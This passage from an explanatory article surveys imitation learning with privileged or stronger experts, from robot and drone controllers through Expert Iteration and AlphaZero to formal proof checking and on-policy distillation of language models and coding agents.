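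Each label is correct for someone who knows what the expert knows, so the label error rate η is zero. The problem is with ε, the learner's disagreement with the labels. An imitator that guesses disagrees with the expert two-thirds of the time, while a learner that enters the code disagrees every time but earns much more reward. Training that minimizes disagreement therefore selects the worse policy. DAgger doesn't help, because it collects more labels from the same expert.

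Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the expert's policy and the one the learner gets by imitation. They prove that a perfect imitator averages the expert's action probabilities over all the states that look the same to the learner. In another of their examples, the learner stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and only the expert knows which end. Half the expert's labels are left and half are right, so the imitator wanders at random until it can see an end. If each end is ten steps away and the learner can see one step ahead, it needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. It would need an average of 19 if it walked steadily in one direction and turned back when it saw that the goal wasn't there.

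Averaging can cause failures even when the learner has enough information. A drone can pass a tree on either side, but the average of the two paths may go through the trunk. Loquercio's network avoided this by generating three separate paths and choosing one.

### Deciding when to ignore the expert

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, has the learner imitate the expert only where its own observations are enough to predict the expert's action. Elsewhere it learns from rewards. To find out which case applies, they train an extra policy purely by imitation, using only what the learner can see. Let d be the distance between the expert's action probabilities and this extra policy's. Then

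w = e^(−αd)

loss = w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reward-based loss),

where α is a number the engineers choose. If the extra policy reproduces the expert's choice, d is close to 0 and w is close to 1, so the learner imitates. In front of the doors, the extra policy can give the right door a probability of only one-third. With the distance measure used in the paper, d is then about 1.1. If α is 4, for example, w is about 0.01, and the learner almost entirely ignores the labels.

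In the door task, learners trained this way earned the full reward of 1. Pure imitation averaged −0.59, close to the predicted −⅔. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 0, the reward for avoiding the gamble but never entering the right code. On a more realistic task, navigating to given coordinates in simulated homes, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. When the task was to find a type of object instead, ADVISOR did much better than imitation but no better than reinforcement learning.

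The method also worked despite some wrong labels. In one test, the expert gave random commands whenever the learner came near the goal. Imitation scored 0.02 out of 1, and the best ADVISOR methods scored 0.94. The method gives random labels little weight because they are impossible to predict. However, if an expert made the same mistake every time, the learner could easily predict it and would copy it at nearly full weight.

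### Throwing out labels the learner can't use

Another option is to delete the misleading labels before training. *VLX-Go* (Lee, Ying and Zhao, 2026) trained a simulated robot to follow a person described in words, for example through a building with other people in it. The expert was a program that knew everyone's exact position, while the learner had only camera images and the description.

When the learner lost sight of the person, the expert kept issuing confident commands to chase someone who was no longer in the picture. Training on these labels taught the learner to speed up with nothing in view to justify it, and Lee and colleagues report that collisions rose sharply, though they give no figure. They then kept a label only in these situations:

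- The person is well framed in the image and at a suitable distance.
- The robot is within 1.2 meters of the person, where the expert backs away.
- The robot has just lost the person after keeping them in view for at least a second. These labels count for at most two seconds, while the person is still in the learner's recent images.

The table shows results on 1,405 test runs per task.

| | Success | Collisions |
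|---|---|---|
| Following among other people, before DAgger | 55.80% | 12.10% |
| The same, after DAgger with filtered labels | 58.22% | 10.11% |
| Following one of several similar people, before | 60.64% | 9.40% |
| The same, after | 60.93% | 10.39% |

These gains are small. When Lee and colleagues tested the same model twice, about 23% of runs ended differently. If such changes are equally likely in either direction, two tests of one model would typically differ by about 18 successes. The improvement of 34 successes among other people is therefore probably real. With similar people, successes rose by four and collisions also increased. The expert succeeded in about 85% of runs on both tasks.

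Filtering removes labels from states where the learner is badly lost, even though DAgger exists largely to label such states. A lost robot should perhaps stop and look around, but the expert can't demonstrate this because it always knows where the person is and never needs to look.

### Changing the expert so that the learner can follow

If the expert is a computer program, engineers can also change how it behaves. Wu and colleagues rewarded their expert for keeping the opening in view, so that the network copying it would usually see the opening too. *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2026) describes a drone expert that receives exact distances to obstacles and could fly sideways, but is rewarded for facing the direction it is supposed to fly. In both cases, a person had to predict what the learner would need to see.

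*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) made this adjustment automatic. The expert maximizes its reward minus a penalty for differing from the learner's predicted action. In one test, a short path leads through a field of lava, but the learner can't distinguish path from lava. An ordinary expert takes the short path, and learners trained by cloning or DAgger can't follow it. With the penalty, the expert walks around the field, which takes longer but is easy to copy. In a drone task, the penalty led the expert to point its camera forward without a special reward for doing so.

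Balancing the penalty against the reward can be hard. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) instead limits the information the expert can use. One network turns the expert's observation of each moment into a list of numbers, and another does the same with the learner's. Training makes the two lists for the same moment similar and the lists for different moments distinct. Facts that only the expert can observe don't help with this matching, so they tend to drop out of the lists. The expert then learns to act from its lists alone, and afterward the learner uses the same policy with its own lists.

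The method was tested in simulation. In Corners, the goal is in one of four corners and only the expert knows which. In TunnelVision, the expert sees obstacles on all sides, while the learner sees only what is in front of it and must turn to see more. CollectHealth is a navigation task in a 3D scene. The figures are the learner's success rates.

| | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
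| Behavioral cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Messikommer and colleagues' penalty | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning with no expert | 100% | 100% | 78% |

In the first two tasks, a learner with no expert did better than one that copied an unrestricted privileged expert. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners the same information as the expert, the older methods matched or came close to the expert's performance. This is good evidence that the missing information had caused the failures. They also checked whether the expert's lists still revealed the goal in Corners. A network trained to guess the corner from the lists was right 25.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

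The restriction is fragile. When reward-based training could also alter the networks that produce the lists, the expert's private knowledge leaked back in, and the learner's success rate in Corners fell to 28%. RAIL has no formal guarantee that the learner can reproduce everything the expert does, and it needs observations from both at the same moments.

An expert can have a hidden advantage over the learner just by knowing how long it has been waiting. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit letter-shaped pegs into slots with about 4 millimeters of clearance. Their scripted expert almost always succeeded, but it sometimes held still for 10 to 25 steps to let things settle. The learner had no memory, and it carried out eight steps of its plan before looking again. When it saw an image labeled "hold", it held still, so the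 image didn't change and it held still again. One version of the network failed all 240 attempts, usually because it kept gripping a correctly placed peg until time ran out.

The team limited the pauses to three steps and made the expert release the peg as soon as it was in place. They also found that the expert's corrections began by lifting the arm, while its demonstrations moved straight down. A learner trained on both often hovered where the two kinds of label cancelled out. After the team made the corrections continue from the arm's current height and ran another round of takeovers, failures to grasp the peg fell from 88 to 11 in 480 attempts. Over the whole project, the official score for the task rose from 0.44 to 0.88. The last part of that rise came with much more data, but an earlier version had already improved from 34 to 61 successes in 80 local tests with 6% fewer training runs.

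## Board games and formal proofs checked by exact rules

Engineers could compute good labels for the acrobatic drones from the start because they knew the physics and had chosen the path. The board game Go has simple rules, but no person or program can work out the right move in most positions. Programs have still learned to play Go far better than any person by using a search as their expert, which gets stronger as the learner does.

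### Expert Iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called its version of this training loop Expert Iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White the left edge to the right. A finished connection for one player blocks the other, so every game has exactly one winner.

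The learner is a neural network that gives each possible move a probability without looking ahead. The expert is a much slower program that does look ahead, and it uses the learner to decide which moves to examine. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner plays games against itself, and a computer stores positions from them.
2. In each stored position, the expert searches ahead and produces a label.
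3. A learning algorithm fits a new learner to the labels.
4. The new learner replaces the old one inside the expert, and the procedure returns to step 1.

Anthony and colleagues point out that if the dataset keeps all earlier labels, the method without step 4 is DAgger.

The expert's method is Monte Carlo tree search, which plays thousands of simulated games from the current position. At each move in a simulated game, it picks the option with the highest value of

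r/n + c√(log N / n) + wp/(n + 1).

Here n is the number of times the search has tried that move, r is the total reward from those tries, N is the number of times it has visited the position, p is the learner's probability for the move, and c and w are constants. The first term favors moves that have done well so far, the second favors moves the search has rarely tried, and the third favors moves the learner rates highly. The third term shrinks as the search tries the move more often. With w at 100, as in the Hex tests, and p at 0.6, it is about 5.5 after ten tries, much larger than the average result r/n, but only 0.01 after 6,000 tries. The learner's probabilities therefore determine which moves the search tries first, while the results of the simulated games largely determine which move it ends up preferring.

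In the simplest version, each simulated game is played to the end with random moves, and the rules determine the winner. The label is each move's share of the tries. If one move received 7,500 of 10,000 tries, another 2,000 and a third 500, the label is 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05.

Anthony and colleagues first ran DAgger with a fixed search as the expert. After three extra rounds of 100,000 labels each, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. It used no lookahead, but played only about as well as its expert. They then used the network to guide the search, and this new search beat the original in 97% of games. A search with twice as many simulated games but no network won only 56%. After repeated rounds of improvement, later learners comfortably beat the experts that had taught earlier ones.

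The finished program, a search guided by the trained network, played against MoHex 1.0, the latest publicly available version of MoHex. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009.

| MoHex's search for each move | Games won by Expert Iteration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated games | 75.3% |
| 100,000 simulated games | 59.3% |
| 4 seconds, with an endgame solver | 55.6% |

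Expert Iteration used 10,000 simulated games per move throughout. The board was 9 by 9, smaller than in most tournaments, and Anthony and colleagues couldn't obtain a newer, considerably stronger version of MoHex. The results show that the loop can produce a strong player from the rules alone, but not that this player was the best at Hex.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Researchers at DeepMind developed the same loop independently and ran it with about 100,000 times as much computation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and trained without human games. Its network gives a probability for each move and estimates who will win. The search runs 1,600 simulations per move and uses this estimate to judge the positions it reaches, so it doesn't need to finish the simulated games.

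Each position from a game of self-play gets two labels. One is π, the search's probability for each move. The other is z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network to minimize

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first part shrinks as the value estimate approaches the actual result, and the second is lowest when the network's move probabilities match the search's.

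The rules determine the game's result z even when the search's move probabilities π are wrong. Suppose the network overrates a certain kind of position. The search then favors moves that lead to such positions and labels those moves as good. Games that reach these positions tend to end in losses, so later training lowers the network's estimate and later searches avoid them. DAgger can't correct a person who misreads every skid in the same way, because its only standard is that person's labels.

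The correction still depends on how well the program plays. The rules determine who won a game between two copies of the program, but not who would have won with perfect play. If neither copy finds the move that refutes a bad plan, the plan may keep winning. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although they are among the first things people learn about Go.

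In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted those moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better than it within 24 hours.

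They also trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone scored 3,055, and the network with search scored 5,185. The expert was still far ahead of the learner after 29 million games, so its labels remained useful, whereas a fixed expert's labels would have stopped helping once the learner caught up.

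*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its program, AlphaZero, used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. It scored a draw as 0. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

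### Move 37

An earlier version of AlphaGo, which had learned first from human games and then from self-play, played Lee Sedol in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone in a largely open area on the right of the board. One of the English-language commentators, a very strong player, called the move very surprising, and the other thought it was a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game and the match, and professionals came to admire the move.

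If professionals had been labeling AlphaGo's positions, nearly all of them would have chosen a move other than move 37, and training on their labels would have made AlphaGo less likely to play it. They could see the whole board and had studied the game for most of their lives, but they didn't yet know that this kind of move could work, so slower playback or a better view wouldn't have helped.

But a win doesn't prove that every move in it was good. One of AlphaGo's researchers told the University of Toronto that it is generally hard to say which moves in a game of Go are decisive. The search could also misjudge an unusual move. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and AlphaGo lost. That move is generally considered the turning point. Training needs very many games partly because each one gives only a single exact result,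 which is weak evidence about any one move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may be able to learn to judge such moves once a machine has shown them. According to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Fan Hui, the European champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, said playing it had made him a better player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to measure this kind of learning in chess.

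They first had to find something to teach. AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into thousands of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights on those numbers, written v, and looked for weights that distinguish the line of play AlphaZero's search chose from lines it rejected. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the internal numbers after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, they required

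v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

and took the solution with the smallest total weight, which sets most of the weights to zero. For concepts that the chosen line avoids, they reversed the inequality. The positions came from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, so the concepts were probably ones the program had learned late.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the team took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some examples, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The team then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they didn't fit patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games.

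Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four of the remaining concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
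|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The paper prints the fourth player's last score as 7 of 15, but its other figures fit 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then pulled it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. White can therefore give up the queen for a bishop and a knight later and still come out ahead, whereas without the pawn's advance White would be losing.

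Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent, an overall change this large would occur by chance in about one of 40 such studies. The study had no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

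Even after the lesson, the grandmasters chose a different move from AlphaZero in 28 of 52 puzzles. If AlphaZero's move was always the only right one, their label error rate η was 54%. The true rate was probably lower, because some positions may have had several good moves. The positions were also unusually difficult.

The results suggest that experts can get better at judging unfamiliar states when a stronger player shows them examples. This requires that a stronger player already exists and that the learners can tell it is stronger, which they can do in chess from match results. The study's measure could not have detected a bad lesson, since a grandmaster who picked up one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have scored as improved. The grandmasters and AlphaZero also had much knowledge in common. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the network, even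 though it was trained without human games. An AI working in a field that people barely understand might have much less in common with them.

### From final scores to finished proofs

In mathematics, checking a formal proof can serve much like the final score in a board game. In Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, people or AI systems can write definitions, statements and arguments precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The state is what remains to be proved, and an action is the next step of the argument. A learner can propose steps, a search can try many of them, and any complete proof that passes the check provides labels for the steps it used.

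Feedback from proof search is more lopsided than in Go, where every game produces a result. When a proof search fails, the statement may be false or the search may not have gone far enough. Searching for a proof of a hard problem can therefore use a lot of computation before it produces a single positive label.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, asks whether smooth motion under these equations can break down. The proof shows that it can, because the speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can grow without limit in a finite time.

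According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and verify it. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 700 years to read it all.

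Nobody had to label those steps. The agents could follow any number of bad ideas without harming the result, provided that the final proof passed. OpenAI's staff did guide the work. They moved agents over from other problems, gave them an earlier solution to a related question, and passed useful findings between groups. This guidance probably affected how quickly the agents found a proof, but it couldn't make an invalid one pass the check. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned how OpenAI got there so fast, as reported in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, but that dispute is over credit.)

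OpenAI's account doesn't explain what part proof checking played in training the model. The case is therefore better evidence that a checker can replace human review of a long argument than that it can replace a human teacher throughout training.

### What a proof checker certifies

When a proof passes, Lean has confirmed that the formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions by permitted steps. Scientific American reports that this all but guarantees the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, and Quanta Magazine reports that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result. A flaw in the checking software or an unnoticed extra assumption could still let an error through. The larger risk is usually that the formal statement differs from what people meant.

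A formal statement can differ from ordinary mathematics in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean's standard library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, because every operation has to return a value. A theorem about a ratio can therefore hold in Lean even when a mathematician would say the ratio doesn't exist.

A missing condition can do more damage. Suppose someone formalized the Navier–Stokes problem but forgot to require a smooth force. A proof could then make the fluid's speed infinite by pushing it infinitely hard. Lean would accept this proof, and the theorem would be true, but it would not show whether the fluid's own motion can make its speed infinite. To catch the error, someone who understands the subject has to read the statement and every definition it depends on.

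Even a faithful formal statement may not answer the question a reader has in mind. The official prize problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. A and B say that motion with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D say that it can break down when a smooth force is allowed, and OpenAI's system proved these two. Those proofs satisfy the official wording, but Scientific American describes forcing as an often-ignored part of the problem. They leave open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

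Proof checking therefore leaves people with one judgment instead of many, which is whether the formal statement matches what they want proved. They can make it before the search begins, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. But a mistake in the statement affects every proof that follows, just as the drone controller would keep steering into a wall if the reference path went through it.

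Passing the check also doesn't mean people understand the proof. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Lean to verify their own AI-assisted proof about a related set of equations. Buckmaster said the AI's English explanation was barely readable, and he and Alpöge had to start working through the mathematics step by step. Until people have done this, a verified proof may be little help in judging similar proofs.

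### An exact test that is cheap to run

This way of replacing the expert works only if engineers can define success exactly and check it with little computation. In Go, they can do both when the question is who won a finished game. The best move is just as well defined, but identifying it with certainty would mean following more continuations than any computer could examine. The search can only estimate which move is best, and millions of easily computed final scores keep the estimates from becoming too inaccurate. In mathematics, finding a proof can take far more work than checking it. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem in the "millions of dollars", as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports.

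Many important tasks fail one of the conditions. A medical trial can have a precise measure of success, such as survival after five years, but nobody can run millions of trials to train a learner. People can judge an essay in minutes, but no rule determines whether their judgment is right. Amplification, covered in a later section, uses a similar loop but replaces the exact rules with a person. Without exact rules, a stronger search can produce worse results, because it also gets better at finding answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

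## Language models teaching weaker language models

A game of Go gives a program one exact result for all its moves. Similarly, a language model that trains on math problems with known answers gets one verdict on the final answer for thousands of words of working. A stronger language model can give much more detailed feedback. It can read the learner's unfinished answer at any point and indicate what should come next, so it can serve as DAgger's expert, and it can be queried repeatedly without fatigue.

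### On-policy distillation

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the computer draws one token according to those probabilities. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token.

In older forms of distillation, a teacher model generates answers and the learner trains to reproduce them. This is behavioral cloning, with the same risk of compounding error. In on-policy distillation, the learner generates the answer. The teacher then computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in that answer, and training moves the learner's probabilities toward the teacher's.

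*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the method to DAgger. In its strict form, on-policy distillation trains only on the current learner's answers, whereas DAgger trains on everything collected so far. The teacher can also supply probabilities for many alternatives instead of a single label.

Let p(v) be the learner's probability for token v at some position, and q(v) the teacher's. A common version of the method minimizes

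Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where t runs over the positions in the learner's answer. The sum is zero if the two models agree everywhere. Many programs estimate it from the one token the learner wrote, using log(q/p) as that token's score. Suppose the learner has written "6 × 7 =" and gives 42 and 48 a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.02. If the learner writes 48, the score is about −3.2, and training makes 48 less likely. If it writes 42, the score is about +0.7, and training makes 42 more likely.

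A language model teacher can see the whole state and has time to respond, because the state is the text, which doesn't change while the teacher reads it. The teacher still has to know how to continue from whatever the learner wrote. Researchers can measure this ability by cutting off the learner's answer partway, letting the teacher finish it, and checking the result. They have rarely been able to measure it in human experts.

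### A good solver can be a poor rescuer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Meet Students Where They Are* and call the result recovery accuracy. It is the probability that the teacher reaches the correct final answer when it continues from the first fraction r of the learner's answer. At r = 0, it is the teacher's ordinary accuracy.

The problems came from five mathematics competitions, with 16 attempts at each. The first teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 60.99% of them from scratch, but only 28.91% when continuing from half of a learner's answer and 22.36% when continuing from 90% of one. A second teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved 46.63% from scratch, 37.08% from half of an answer and 36.51% from 90%.

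The learners' own accuracy is the baseline for these figures. A learner that continues its own partial answer does what it would have done without the cut, so its average accuracy is the same wherever the cut falls. Qwen3-4B's learner solved 12.49% of the problems, so the teacher's lead over it shrank from 48.5 points at the start of an answer to 9.9 points near the end. The second teacher's learner solved 29.58%, and that teacher's lead shrank from about 17 points to 7.

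Recovery accuracy is only an indirect measure of η, the label error rate. A teacher can give a good next token and still go wrong later, and it can reach a correct final answer through unsound steps. But if a teacher usually can't reach the correct answer from a given point, its choice of next step there is doubtful.

### Length, authorship and mistakes

Zhang and colleagues note that they didn't test the teachers on texts of similar length written by the teachers themselves or by unrelated models, so they can't fully separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of its length.

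Their argument about the learner's constant accuracy fills part of this gap. It also applies to a teacher that continues its own unfinished answers with the same settings, so length alone shouldn't lower the teacher's accuracy when it continues text it wrote. The argument leaves open whether any text from another model would lower that accuracy, or only text with mistakes in it.

Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O²PD*, had a teacher model and its learner each continue the other's partial answers. On a standard set of math problems, the learner scored 73.8% alone and the teacher 85.8%. As each model received more of the other's answer, the teacher did worse and the learner did better, so continuing another model's text is not harmful in itself.

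Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, controlled for length more directly. They had the teacher and the learner each continue from the same point in a learner's answer, then measured how certain the teacher was about the next token at the same distance into each continuation. The teacher grew more certain along its own continuation but not along the learner's. This shows only that authorship affects the teacher's certainty at equal length. Song and Zheng describe tests on code and mathematics in which a teacher's confidence did not consistently predict its reliability.

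*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how a learner's mistakes affect its teacher. The teacher and learner are the same model, except that the teacher also receives a correct reference solution. When the learner's attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the teacher's accuracy fell as it received more of the attempt, even though it had the reference solution. When the attempt had ended correctly, the teacher's accuracy stayed level or rose. Some difference was to be expected, because a longer piece of a failed attempt is more likely to contain the mistake that ruined it. An unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain the fall, because the teacher's own model produced both kinds of attempt.

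So the teacher's advice seems weakest in the states the learner reaches after making a mistake, which are the states DAgger was designed to label.

### Training the teacher to recover

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train the teacher on the learner's unfinished answers before distillation begins:

1. The learner writes four answers to each training problem, and the computer keeps one at random.
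2. The computer cuts that answer at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length.
3. The teacher writes eight continuations.
4. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely.
5. The engineers then freeze the teacher and run ordinary on-policy distillation.

The learner's text is only context, so the teacher doesn't learn to write like the learner. Nobody has to mark where the learner went wrong, and the teacher can fix the learner's argument or abandon it.

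The table shows the teachers' accuracy before and after this training, on the same unfinished answers.

| Share of learner's answer | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | DeepSeek 7B before | DeepSeek 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.99% | 54.39% | 46.63% | 49.14% |
| 25% | 32.76% | 50.46% | 40.32% | 44.80% |
| 50% | 28.91% | 49.88% | 37.08% | 43.36% |
| 75% | 24.82% | 48.56% | 37.73% | 44.34% |
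| 90% | 22.36% | 47.68% | 36.51% | 43.83% |

Qwen3-4B's success rate from nearly finished answers more than doubled, so many of its earlier failures came from a lack of skill rather than from unrecoverable states like that of the falling bicycle. Recovery is easier in text because a writer can always say that the last page was wrong and start again. The original teacher apparently rarely did this successfully.

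The adapted teachers also produced better learners. The next table gives the learners' average scores on the same five competitions. The "extra practice" column is for teachers that had the same amount of reinforcement learning but always started each problem from scratch. The third teacher, JustRL, was already trained this way, so it has no separate figure in that column.

| Teacher | Learner before | Original teacher | Teacher with extra practice | Adapted teacher |
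|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.49% | 31.52% | 31.97% | 35.30% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 29.58% | 30.20% | 32.36% | 33.23% |
| JustRL 1.5B | 29.58% | 41.97% | not applicable | 42.79% |

In the first row, adaptation made Qwen3-4B 6.6 points worse at solving problems from scratch, yet its learner improved by 3.78 points, compared with only 0.45 points from ordinary practice. A teacher's own test score is evidently a poor guide to how well it will teach. In the second row, the original teacher barely helped, and most of the improvement came from extra practice of any kind.

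Zhang and colleagues trained each learner once, and they warn against treating the 0.82-point gain in the last row as established. The adapted teacher's lead of 0.87 points over extra practice in the second row is about as small. A second round, using unfinished answers from the improved learner, raised the Qwen learner to 36.57%, but both models also got more training in that round, so the new answers may not have caused the improvement.

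### Asking for less advice, or for longer advice

Other researchers leave the teacher as it is and use less of its feedback. Zu and colleagues train only on the first 20% of each answer, where the teacher is more reliable. With one of their teachers, this restriction alone beat training on the whole answer, and training only on the last 20% did worse than either. Their complete method scored 1.89 to 5.29 points higher than standard on-policy distillation, although a change to the loss function contributed more than the restriction.

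Wang and colleagues keep the teacher's advice on the whole of a correct attempt but only on the start of a failed one. They track the teacher's average uncertainty along both kinds of attempt and set the cutoff where the two curves separate permanently. For Qwen3-4B, the cutoff was 100 tokens, or perhaps 75 words, in answers that could run to tens of thousands of tokens. Average scores were 2.1 to 2.7 points higher than with standard self-distillation, depending on the model's size. Training in mathematics this way lowered the 4B model's score on a coding test from 60.3% to 54.1%, but standard self-distillation lowered it further, to 49.2%.

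These methods discard the teacher's advice on states where the learner is badly lost, much as the person-following robot's engineers did when they filtered its labels. This can be sensible if that advice is mostly bad. Training on the early part of an answer may also stop the learner from getting lost so often, but it can't teach the learner much about how to recover.

Zhou and colleagues instead ask the teacher for more. At the eight points in an answer where the two models disagree most about a token the learner wrote, the teacher writes a short continuation, and the learner trains on that as well. The method chooses each continuation's length, which averaged under six tokens. Among fixed lengths from 2 to 16 tokens, 8 worked best. A longer continuation gives steadier guidance but takes the learner further from anything it would have written. Over five training runs, the smaller of two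 learners scored 38.03% in mathematics and 61.20% in coding, compared with 33.65% and 57.70% under standard on-policy distillation.

### Software agents that learn from a stronger agent

Errors are more likely to compound when a language model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and editing files over dozens of turns. The state is then the whole history of the task. If the agent wrongly decides early on that a bug is in a particular file, everything it does afterward may follow from that mistake.

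Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift. They ran learners and the expert they were trained to copy on the same programming problems, turned each run's history into a list of numbers, and compared the two groups turn by turn. The difference rose sharply between about turns 10 and 30 and kept growing afterward.

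*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies DAgger to LLM agents almost unchanged. Each action is a whole turn, and β is the probability that the teacher, rather than the learner, takes it. The learner trains to reproduce the teacher's text, so the method also works with commercial teacher models whose output probabilities aren't available.

Mixing matters here because, as in *Super Mario Bros.*, a weak learner left to itself soon gets stuck. Random switching seemed to degrade the human driver's labels in the HG-DAgger tests, but a model that reads a written history doesn't rely on the feel of a steering wheel.

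The learners had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. Li and colleagues tested the learners on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Heavy use has made this benchmark a poor measure of absolute ability, but it is still useful for comparing methods within one study.

| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
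| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, switching turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger's leads over on-policy distillation are about 18 and 17 bugs out of 466, so chance could explain much of either lead. But the methods ranked in the same order for both learners, which makes a real advantage more likely. DAgger also helped most where the theory predicts. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B learner solved 20 of 100 test problems, compared with 13 for on-policy distillation. On the learner's own runs, its disagreement with the teacher fell and then rose again under cloning, but stayed low under DAgger.

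Lauffer and colleagues hand over control only once. The learner starts the task, and at a random turn, up to the 30th, the expert takes over and finishes it. In one run, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. They keep a run only if the finished program passes its automated tests, and they train the learner only on the expert's part.

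This resembles HG-DAgger, except that nobody has to notice a problem before the expert steps in. It also checks the expert, which has to continue from the learner's mistakes to the end of the run, when tests show whether the fix works. In DAgger, the expert's labels are often never tried, so nobody can tell whether they would have worked. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert, 62.3% of the shared runs ended in a working fix, compared with 36% of the learner's own runs. Other Claude runs had already solved these problems.

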